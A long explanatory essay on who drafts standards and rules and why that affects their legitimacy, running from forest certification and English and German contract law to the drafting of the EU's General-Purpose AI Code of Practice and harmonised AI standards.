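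Survey experiments also make participation unusually easy to notice. Respondents read that environmental groups joined the negotiations and answer a question about it a minute later, whereas a shopper in a hardware store has probably never heard who negotiated the label on a plank. Saying that groups "took part" also leaves open whether anyone listened to them. The experiments show that participation can make a rule more acceptable to the public, but they are weak evidence that it will do so once people know what the rule does.

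#### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has given outsiders more power than almost any ordinary standards body has. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community representatives founded it in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty. It sets standards for forest management, and products from forests that pass an audit can carry its logo. Its members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones.

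The system has spread to more than 150 million hectares of forest, and retailers were responsible for much of that growth. After the Rainforest Action Network campaigned for a long time against Home Depot, the American hardware chain promised in 1999 to favour certified wood. The approval of environmental groups was valuable to a company in that position because the same groups could organise protests outside its shops.

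Broad participation wasn't necessary for adoption, though. European forest owners set up the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification in 1999 as an alternative to the FSC, and it covers a larger area. Many environmental groups distrust it because of the landowners' influence, but plenty of buyers accept either label.

The FSC has also lost support. Greenpeace International, which had helped found it, gave up its membership in 2018, even though environmental groups held a third of the votes. Greenpeace argued that certification was working in some places and failing in others, particularly where governments were weak or corrupt.

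Research on forest certification gives some support to both sides. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak's *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (2015) estimated that FSC certification reduced deforestation by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter's *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (2018) found no statistically significant effect in Mexico. Both studies compared certified areas with similar uncertified ones, because managers of well-run forests are more likely to seek certification. The label may therefore identify good forestry without causing it, which is the same difficulty Rysman and Simcoe faced with patents.

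#### What participation did for the people at risk

The FSC is a multi-stakeholder initiative, a voluntary scheme in which companies and civil-society groups set standards together. Similar schemes cover clothing factories, palm oil, fishing and mining. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of work at Harvard Law School, spent years examining 40 of these initiatives. Its report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), found that they had not been effective at holding companies to account, getting compensation for victims, or protecting the workers, farmers and communities whom companies might harm.

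One reason was that "civil society" on a governing board usually meant professional campaign groups. Only 13 per cent of the initiatives had members of the affected populations on their boards, and none gave them a majority. A labour organisation in Brussels may care a great deal about garment workers in Dhaka, but its staff don't lose their jobs if it agrees to a weak standard. An initiative can satisfy a balance rule by counting such groups as the workers' representatives, even if no workers have a vote.

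Supporters reply that the initiatives were not designed to replace labour inspectors or courts. They say the initiatives work where the law is weak and depend on companies that can leave at any time, so a stricter scheme might protect nobody because no company would join it. Supporters also point to what the schemes provide, including audits, complaint procedures and a place for companies and their critics to talk. MSI Integrity itself accepted that the initiatives could be useful for learning and building trust. Much of its review assessed their rules and governance, which are better evidence of how well a scheme is equipped to protect people than of what happened to those people.

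The defence reasonably answers the charge that voluntary schemes failed to do the work of governments, but it doesn't explain why so few schemes gave a seat to the people they were supposed to protect. It also creates a problem for companies that use membership as proof of good conduct, because a scheme can't be both a modest forum for discussion and a reliable guarantee to customers.

### Who believes whom

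An endorsement persuades people when it comes from someone who shares their interests or whose actions will affect them. Manufacturers followed the USB sponsors because those firms were going to build the connector into their computers. Bond investors could take some comfort from ICMA's endorsement, as contractors once did from their own association's. Retailers pay attention to environmental groups that can embarrass them. A respected technical committee can persuade engineers who trust its judgment, though they might have chosen much the same technology without its endorsement.

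Members of the public see a rule as somewhat more legitimate when they learn that independent groups helped write it, probably because they know little else about it. Workers and forest communities know much more because they can see whether the factory's fire doors open or the logging has stopped. If their complaints go unanswered, having independent groups on the board will do little to change their minds.

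## How do courts and governments treat jointly drafted texts?

Judges often have to decide how far to trust contract terms that neither party in court negotiated, and some give weight to who wrote the terms. The standard English statement of this idea comes from *Instone v A. Schroeder Music Publishing Company Ltd* (1974), better known as *Schroeder v Macaulay*. In 1966 Tony Macaulay, an unknown songwriter aged about 21, signed a music publisher's standard form with a few alterations. The agreement gave the publisher the worldwide copyright in everything he wrote for five years, or ten if his royalties passed £5,000. The publisher did not have to publish any of his work and could end the agreement on a month's notice, but Macaulay could not end it. The House of Lords held the agreement void as an unreasonable restraint of trade.

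Lord Diplock, one of the five judges, contrasted the publisher's form with bills of lading, charterparties, insurance policies and commodity contracts. Representatives of the commercial interests had settled those terms over many years, and he thought their wide use by evenly matched parties raised a strong presumption that they were fair. Macaulay's publisher had dictated its terms, and no organisation representing songwriters had approved them. Diplock thought the court should therefore be vigilant, although this did not prove that the bargain was unfair. He also noticed that publishers didn't insist on the form when they dealt with established songwriters.

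*Restraint of Trade in Exclusive Service Contracts*, a note in the *Sydney Law Review*, argues that these remarks were not binding because the decision rested on Lord Reid's analysis of what the contract allowed the publisher to do. It also places the songwriter's contract somewhere between a bill of lading and a railway ticket, since only the publisher knew the risks it was running.

Michael Trebilcock, a law professor, objected on economic grounds in 1976 that a firm may refuse to haggle because haggling is expensive, even if it has plenty of competitors. The better question is whether a songwriter who disliked the form could have found a publisher with better terms. Diplock's list was also generous to insurers, who often write policies without their customers' agreement, as Verisk's AI exclusions show.

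### Unclear words

When a term has two plausible meanings, a court may choose the one worse for the party who drafted it. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". Suppose a warehouse's terms exclude liability for "flood damage", and a burst pipe ruins a customer's furniture. If "flood" could mean either rising rivers or any sudden rush of water, the court can choose the first meaning, so the exclusion doesn't apply and the warehouse has to pay. The warehouse could have written a clearer clause, and the rule gives it a reason to do so next time.

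The rule that an ambiguous clause is read against its drafter makes much less sense if associations of warehouses and customers wrote the clause together, because the warehouse is then no more to blame for the ambiguity than the customer. The English Court of Appeal reasoned this way in *Tersons v Stevenage* (1963), a dispute over the civil engineers' standard conditions, which it did not regard as partisan. isurv's *R W Green Ltd v Cade Bros Farms*, a summary of a 1978 case about seed potatoes, reports that the judge took a similar view of the potato merchants' standard terms and read them against the background of the trade.

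In contracts between businesses of equal strength, English courts now give only a small role to the rule that ambiguous terms are read against the party that drafted them, so avoiding the rule through joint drafting brings little benefit. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an ambiguous term in a contract between a business and a consumer takes the meaning that favours the consumer. A builder who uses a JCT home owner contract therefore can't escape an unfavourable reading by showing that a balanced committee wrote it.

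### Potatoes, cabbages and freight

English courts can refuse to enforce a clause that limits a business's liability if the clause is unreasonable. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires them to consider, among other things, the parties' bargaining strength, whether the customer could have bought elsewhere on different terms, and who could have insured the loss.

*R W Green*, decided under an earlier version of this test, shows how much joint drafting can help. A merchant sold farmers £634 worth of seed potatoes that turned out to carry a virus, and the farmers claimed about £6,000 in lost profits. The terms limited their compensation to the price and gave them three days after delivery to complain. The merchants' association had discussed its terms with the National Farmers' Union over many years, and the judge upheld the limit on compensation. But he rejected the three-day deadline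 because nobody could have found the virus by inspecting the potatoes.

In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), a farmer paid about £200 for cabbage seed and lost a crop worth more than £60,000 because the merchant had supplied the wrong variety. The House of Lords refused to enforce the merchant's limit on liability, partly because seed merchants had never negotiated it with the farmers' union. The merchant had also been negligent and could have insured without raising its prices much. And merchants commonly offered more than the limit when they thought a claim was justified, which suggested that they didn't consider the limit fair themselves.

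Courts have considered the terms of the British International Freight Association (BIFA), a forwarders' body, more often. In *Overland Shoes v Schenkers* (1998), an importer wanted to deduct from its forwarder's bill money that it said the forwarder owed it. The Court of Appeal enforced BIFA's terms, which forbade this, partly because representative bodies had discussed the terms and the trade knew them well.

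In *Röhlig v Rock Unique* (2011), an importer of Indian sandstone claimed that its forwarder had overcharged it, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Röhlig (UK) Ltd v Rock Unique Ltd*. The Court of Appeal upheld the ban on deductions and the nine-month deadline for suing in the forwarder's terms. Mondaq's *Rohlig (UK) Limited v Rock Unique Limited* reports the court's reasoning that terms negotiated by representatives of suppliers and customers are likely to strike a fair balance. The importer had also used the forwarder before and should have known its terms.

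The same deadline had survived an earlier challenge for different reasons. By its wording, it ended "all liability whatsoever howsoever arising", according to vLex's *Granville Oil & Chemicals Ltd v Davis Turner & Company Ltd*. The trial judge thought this unreasonable because it seemed to protect even a fraudulent forwarder. The appeal court decided that the clause did not cover fraud and enforced it. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a digest of cases, reports that the court relied on the parties' equal bargaining strength and on the customer's chance to contract on other terms. The court could have reached this result without knowing who wrote the clause.

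BIFA's terms have also failed in court. In one case, a forwarder agreed to insure medical equipment but didn't, and the equipment was lost. The trial judge awarded the customer its full value of £8,589.66, and the Court of Appeal agreed, according to the judgment on BAILII, a free legal database. A low limit on a forwarder's liability is reasonable when the customer can insure the goods, but much harder to justify when the forwarder's own mistake left the goods uninsured.

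The English courts treat joint negotiation as evidence of fairness. Hamlins' *Court refuses summary judgment on reasonableness of BIFA standard TCs* describes a more recent case in which the judge would not uphold BIFA's terms without a trial, because their reasonableness depended on the facts. This caution is sensible because a small importer of sandstone may never have belonged to any body that negotiated with the forwarders, and the negotiators who agreed on a general limit may not have considered a forwarder who forgets to buy insurance.

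### The German construction terms

German law gives jointly drafted terms stronger protection than a favourable presumption. A committee of public authorities and construction associations drafts the VOB/B, a set of general conditions for building work dating from 1926, so both clients and contractors have seats. German courts can normally strike down any standard term that puts the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage. In 1982 the Federal Court of Justice exempted the VOB/B from this review of individual clauses if the parties had agreed to it as a whole.

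The argument for the exemption is that each side in the negotiations accepted some terms in exchange for others. The VOB/B usually makes contractors liable for defects in a building for four years, whereas the Civil Code sets five. In return, it gives clients advantages such as a broad right to order changes to the design. If a court struck out only the four-year period, clients would regain the fifth year of liability and still keep the advantages they had won in the negotiations.

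This argument fails once a party changes the package. Courts at first tolerated small changes, but in 2004 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that any departure from the substance of the VOB/B ends the exemption. If a developer extends its time for paying the final bill from 30 days to 60, the contractor can challenge every clause in the VOB/B that favours the developer. The developer remains bound by the clauses that favour the contractor because it put the terms forward. In 2023, in a dispute over an altered contract, the court struck down the clause that let a client dismiss a contractor for defects found before completion. It found the clause too harsh because it applied even to trivial defects.

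The exemption gives parties a strong reason to leave the form unchanged, which neither BIMCO's labels nor the American contractors' endorsements could provide. It also keeps the text uniform, so a ruling on one contract helps others who have signed the same form.

A consumer association challenged the use of the VOB/B in contracts with homeowners. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that courts must review each clause in those contracts, even if the parties had used the VOB/B unchanged. Consumers had no seat on the committee that drafted it, so the committee's compromise between public authorities and builders was no evidence that the terms were fair to them. A highway department that builds every year may accept a shorter liability period in return for the right to order changes, but a family building one house may gain little from that trade.

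Parliament wrote the exemption into the Civil Code with effect from 2009. It now covers contracts with businesses and public bodies that include the current VOB/B as a whole and without changes of substance. Courts still fully review consumer contracts. The line between businesses and consumers is convenient but doesn't quite match the reason for the exemption. The law treats a baker who commissions a new shop as represented on the committee, but public authorities fill most of the client side, so the baker had hardly more of a voice than a family building a house.

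### How technical standards get into law

Courts usually interpret a standard form contract after the parties have signed it, but a government can write a technical standard into law before anyone has agreed to follow it.

Governments give standards legal force most directly through incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation names a standard and requires people to follow it. American fire and building codes work this way. The National Fire Protection Association, where steel makers packed the vote on plastic conduit, writes many of them, and the International Code Council writes most of the rest. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that these model codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. It says governments almost always adopt them because insurers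 grade communities on how rigorously they enforce the codes and set prices accordingly. Small towns also can't afford to write their own rules on wiring and fire exits.

A law that adopts a code or standard normally specifies the edition. If a town has adopted the 2021 building code, the 2024 edition doesn't bind builders there until the council adopts it. A law that adopted "the latest edition" would mean less work for the council, but it would let a private committee change the town's law without a public vote. American courts have often rejected such laws for that reason.

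Circular A-119, a White House budget office policy, and a 1995 statute also require federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard has to report why. Under the circular's 2016 revision, a consensus body should be open and balanced, follow due process, hear appeals, and seek general agreement. Drafting bodies therefore have a practical reason to follow rules on voting and balance, because the government is more likely to use their texts if they do.

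The European Union leaves the standard formally voluntary. A law on toys, for example, sets general safety requirements, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the technical details. Once the Commission accepts the result and cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a toy that meets this harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The authorities can still act if the toy proves dangerous.

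Harmonised standards are voluntary, but manufacturers have a financial reason to follow them. A toy maker that follows harmonised standards covering all the requirements can usually certify the toy itself. If it uses another method, it has to pay an independent body to examine the design. The EU's AI Act uses the same system.

| Route | What the government does | Can a firm do something else? | What it asks of the drafters |
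|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Names an edition in a law or regulation | Usually only if the law accepts an equivalent | Depends on the government |
| Circular A-119 | Prefers consensus standards to its own | Depends on how the agency uses the standard | Openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus |
| EU presumption of conformity | Requests a standard, checks it and cites it | Yes, but the firm has to prove compliance another way | Access for small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups, without a quota of votes |

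### Paying to read the rules

Most standards bodies sell their texts and rely on copyright to stop others from giving them away. When a standard becomes part of the law, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal materials online, has fought this in the United States and Europe.

Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright, according to *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, a record kept by the EU's fundamental rights agency. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that people need to be able to read the law to know their rights and duties, so there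 was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024), a notice from two European standards bodies, emphasised that copyright was "not in question". That is a fair reading, but the copyright is worth less when people have a right to ask the Commission for a free copy. *Harmonized Standards in the Public Domain?* criticises the judgment for taking too permissive a view of the public interest. It argues that harmonised standards are private documents, in principle subject to intellectual property rights, and that unconditional access raises competition concerns.

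American courts have reached similar results by different reasoning. Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two small Texas towns on his website, and in 2002 a federal appeals court held that he could, because the codes had become law. Three standards bodies, including the National Fire Protection Association, sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Public.Resource.Org's free, non-commercial posting was fair use, an exception to copyright. Like the European court, the Washington court avoided deciding whether the standards had lost their copyright. The standards bodies had not shown that the postings seriously damaged their sales, perhaps because many customers need newer editions than those incorporated into law.

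The standards bodies' concern about money is legitimate. Committees need staff, meetings and websites, even if the experts are unpaid. If sales fall, the bodies may have to rely more on membership fees, which manufacturers can afford more easily than consumer groups can. Free access could then make the committees less balanced. But the IETF has always given its standards away, and a government that wants to use a private text as law could pay for the public's access to it.

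### When private drafters make law

Critics object that these arrangements let unelected people write the law. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards, particularly for AI, stressing that standards, unlike laws, are voluntary and spread mainly through the market. They concede a possible democratic deficit and a risk of industry capture, but argue that critics should compare standards with real regulation, which has its own faults, rather than with an ideal. This defence is good for a standard that firms can ignore, somewhat weaker for a harmonised standard that is expensive to avoid, and much weaker for a fire code that a city enforces with fines.

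Agreement between both sides of an industry isn't enough to justify binding everyone else. A 1930s American law let most coal producers and representatives of most miners agree on wages and hours that bound the entire industry. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) because it gave some private parties power over competitors who might have opposite interests. In 2025 the Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because a public agency kept the final decision. A standards committee can therefore supply the text as long as an official body decides whether to make it law.

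A government's decision to adopt a code can be a formality. A council may adopt 700 pages on the advice of one building inspector, though few of its members have read them. But governments do reject parts of a code when the objections are strong enough. The International Code Council's 2009 code for houses required sprinklers in new homes. Builders complained about the cost, and many states removed the requirement. Only California and Maryland adopted it statewide. Most legislatures thus sided with the builders, who had lost in the committee. This was a democratic check or a victory for a well-organised lobby, depending on how many lives the sprinklers would have saved for the money.

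CSIS raises a related worry about insurers, who set safety conditions for their customers without being accountable to the public. It answers that legislation is often politically impossible or out of date by the time it passes. Speed is a good reason to let private experts write the first version of a rule, but it doesn't justify binding people who had no say in it. Residents who dislike their town's fire code can vote against the council that adopted it, but German home owners had no vote over the VOB/B's drafting committee. The court's review of each clause therefore gave them protection that the committee's internal balance could not.

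## How are frontier AI safety standards being drafted?

The safety texts for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are less than four years old, whereas builders, clients and judges have had a century to argue about who should write the German construction terms and whom they should bind. In Europe, independent experts wrote a code of practice for these models, while a formal committee is working on standards for other kinds of AI. The United States has a mixture of government guidance, developers' own texts, state laws and a voluntary accord between developers and the White House.

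### A code that independent experts wrote

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. The Act gives little guidance on how to do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

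Under the safety chapter, a company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of a particular model. Every signatory must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with the limits in its framework.
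4. It adds safeguards if necessary and decides whether to go ahead.
5. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and then monitors the model in use and reports serious incidents.

Each company sets its own limits in the first step, so two companies could both follow the Code faithfully and release models with different levels of risk.

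#### Who held the pen

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a progress page from March 2025, reports that the AI Office opened the drafting process in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. They included model providers, firms that build on the models, copyright holders, civil-society groups and academics. A public consultation had already drawn more than 430 responses. The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups and appointed independent experts to chair them. Thirteen experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). One was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

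The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within about two weeks, a quarter of the time that ISO normally allows for a committee draft. The second draft came out on 19 December, and the meetings to discuss it were in mid-January. A large company could assign a legal team to the draft over the holidays, but a charity with one policy officer probably couldn't. The AI Office had planned to finish in May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July.

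None of the participants had a vote. The chairs decided which comments to accept, and the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then judged whether the result was adequate. The procedure resembles the American architects' revisions of A201, except that the drafters in Brussels did not belong to the industry they were writing for. They could also settle a dispute without waiting for either side to give in, which helps explain how they finished in a little over nine months.

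#### The separate workshops

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings that everyone could attend. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that providers were the Code's "main addressees", and said the AI Office was keeping the discussions transparent.

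The workshops made practical sense because only the developers know how they test unreleased models and what a given safeguard costs. But that is also a reason to hear their critics in the same room, because the chairs need someone who can tell whether a test that a company calls impossible is only expensive.

### Who signed, and who objected

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

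Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories. By September the Commission listed 21, as eight organisations were no longer on the list and one had joined. The eight were little-known organisations such as Lawise and Humane Technology, and some may not have been providing general-purpose models. Every large developer on the April list, including Anthropic and Mistral, was still there in September.

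Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed.

Meta had complained that the Code requires too much. The Commission could reply that signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board also confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. This addresses concerns that the Code leaves out some of the Act's duties, but it doesn't resolve Meta's complaint, because a text can cover every duty in the Act and still add others.

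A week before the final text came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to suspend parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025.

Civil-society groups had the opposite complaint. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting because it thought industry had too much influence. Other groups objected that the risks every company must examine did not include discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. In the final text, the experts told companies to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but let them judge which of these were systemic. The groups had reason to be dissatisfied, because a company has less work to do if it decides that none are.

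IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs. The participants influenced the text, but "co-designed" overstates their role, since they could comment but 13 other people made the decisions.

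The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, points out that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A company that signs the Code has strong evidence in its favour, but not the legal protection that a toy maker gets by following a harmonised standard.

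### After enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Two days earlier, Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) described OpenAI's account of how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. This account is evidence that a leading developer uses the Code, though it is the developer's own.

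The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. That is more companies than have fully signed the Code, so although the Code covers most of the best-known Western developers, many other providers remain outside it.

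Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the AI Office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, a company that refuses to sign gains less freedom than it might seem, because the AI Office will still compare the company's methods with the Code's chapters.

The people who apply the Code are still working out what it means. Commitment 8 requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) but doesn't fully explain how they differ. More than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed the commitment's wording, context and purpose, much as a lawyer would a statute, and added a checklist for companies.

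Signatories also discuss interpretation with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office explained that a company's risk assessment after release can include data on how people use the model. It also said that companies may rely on the argument that a model adds little to existing dangers ("marginal risk") only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade article, describes both points.

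*Hydrolevel* showed that interpreting a text can matter as much as drafting it. The taskforce has better safeguards than the boiler committee had, since a public authority chairs it and publishes a report. But the civil-society groups and copyright holders who commented on the drafts don't belong to it. They can use a complaint tool that the AI Office introduced in August, along with a whistleblower channel, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

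### The slower formal route

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for these systems. JTC 21, the joint AI committee they set up in June 2021, is responsible for the work. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so JTC 21 is not writing the frontier safety rules. Its work still shows how an ordinary consensus committee handles AI as a legal deadline approaches.

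#### Who sits on JTC 21

National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts and cast the votes. Four organisations that receive EU funding to represent outside interests also take part, as the European Commission explained in a long reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

- Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
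- The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group that tries to widen participation.
- ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.
- ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions.

The grants help, but they are small for the amount of work. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 to cover their work on every kind of European standard.

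People disagree about industry's share of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in early 2025 and found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. The Commission holds no official figures, but cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be accurate if some consultants described themselves as independent. Experts from large companies may also have been less likely to answer a questionnaire about diversity.

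*The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), by the human rights group WITNESS, describes drafting rooms filled "overwhelmingly by company representatives" because few public-interest groups can spare the time. WITNESS joined the process through the British standards body in March 2026. The Commission considers a central role for industry reasonable, since firms have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

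The public can't settle the question from a membership list, because JTC 21's list omits members' employers, unlike the rosters that American committees must disclose under ANSI's rules. Under the code of conduct, participants are also not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission argued that the Court of Justice's ruling on free access to harmonised standards doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*. In a follow-up letter, the Ombudsman noted that the court had taken no position on such documents. But by the time a standard has legal effect, it is too late for the public to object to how the committee wrote it.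 In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

#### Missed dates and a shortcut

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. A presentation to the Council of the EU gave three reasons: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. A Commission review in February 2025 had found problems with the drafts, including how detailed their requirements were and how they fitted together.

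In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness, 2025) adds that the committee would pause new projects and that drafts could be published without a formal vote if they passed public enquiry.

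National bodies normally approve the text in a formal vote after the committee has dealt with comments from the enquiry. Suppose an enquiry draft requires a company to test hiring software on at least 1,000 past applications, and the committee lowers this to 200 after manufacturers complain. A country that supported the draft because of the higher number can change its vote in the formal vote, but if there isn't one, its earlier approval stands.

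Leaders of several of the standards projects asked the boards to reinstate the consensus process and objected to drafting groups of "handpicked experts" (MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, also reported committee members' warnings that the measures could undermine consensus. The standards bodies replied that the departure from that process was "exceptional" (MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say*).

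The boards had a problem because companies would soon have to follow a law without the standards meant to help them do so. A small group can also write more clearly than a committee of more than 100. But the objectors were leading the projects, so the boards were overruling some of the people who knew the drafts best.

In 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It officially gave the missing standards as one of the reasons. The delay was fair to companies that were waiting for the standards, but firms that dislike the duties also learned that a late standard can postpone the law, so they have less reason to compromise next time.

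JTC 21's first harmonised standard sets out a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI. The standards bodies published it in July 2026, according to WITNESS, and the European Parliament's briefing gives October as the date it was published as a harmonised standard. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the Commission has cited it in the *Official Journal*, so companies that follow it are presumed to comply with that part of the Act. The draft was ready for public enquiry in October 2025, so the standard is weak evidence of whether the small drafting group saved time. WITNESS expected the remaining standards by early 2027.

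The first standard took about 41 months from request to citation, more than four times as long as the Code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard, because the Code lets companies choose their own risk limits, while a harmonised standard must be precise enough for someone to test compliance. The Commission nonetheless proposed reforms in October 2026 that would cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reported. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to include small firms and civil society and expand the use of other technical specifications when standards are late.

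### An international standard for managing AI

JTC 21 could build on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Their AI committee wrote it under the ordinary rules.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, so a bank with a customer-service chatbot and a laboratory training a frontier model can both obtain a certificate.

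Because the standard is so broad, it doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them, or when a company should stop. Suppose a company decides to release a model unless the model can design a new pathogen without human help. An auditor can check whether the company recorded this decision, ran the tests it had planned and told its managers about the results, but the standard gives the auditor no basis for saying the limit is too high.

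The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" between the two texts' concepts of risk and between their aims. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes the danger that a product fails to sell. The Act is concerned with harm to people, which a company could neglect while managing risk well in ISO's sense.

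Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification, as have several large cloud companies. Their customers often ask suppliers for such certificates, so adoption is real, but it is mostly evidence of orderly management.

### What American developers follow

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so nobody has had to write one text that companies can follow to show they comply with such a law. Drafting is spread among a federal agency, the companies and the states.

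#### NIST and its AI centre

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups an organisation's work into four functions: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. NIST received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations while writing it. As with the European Code, outsiders commented and the agency decided. But NIST's own staff wrote the framework, and the government did not require anyone to follow it.

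State laws can give such a text legal weight. Texas, for example, lets a company defend itself against some claims under its AI law by showing that it substantially followed NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but one that ignores it loses a possible defence.

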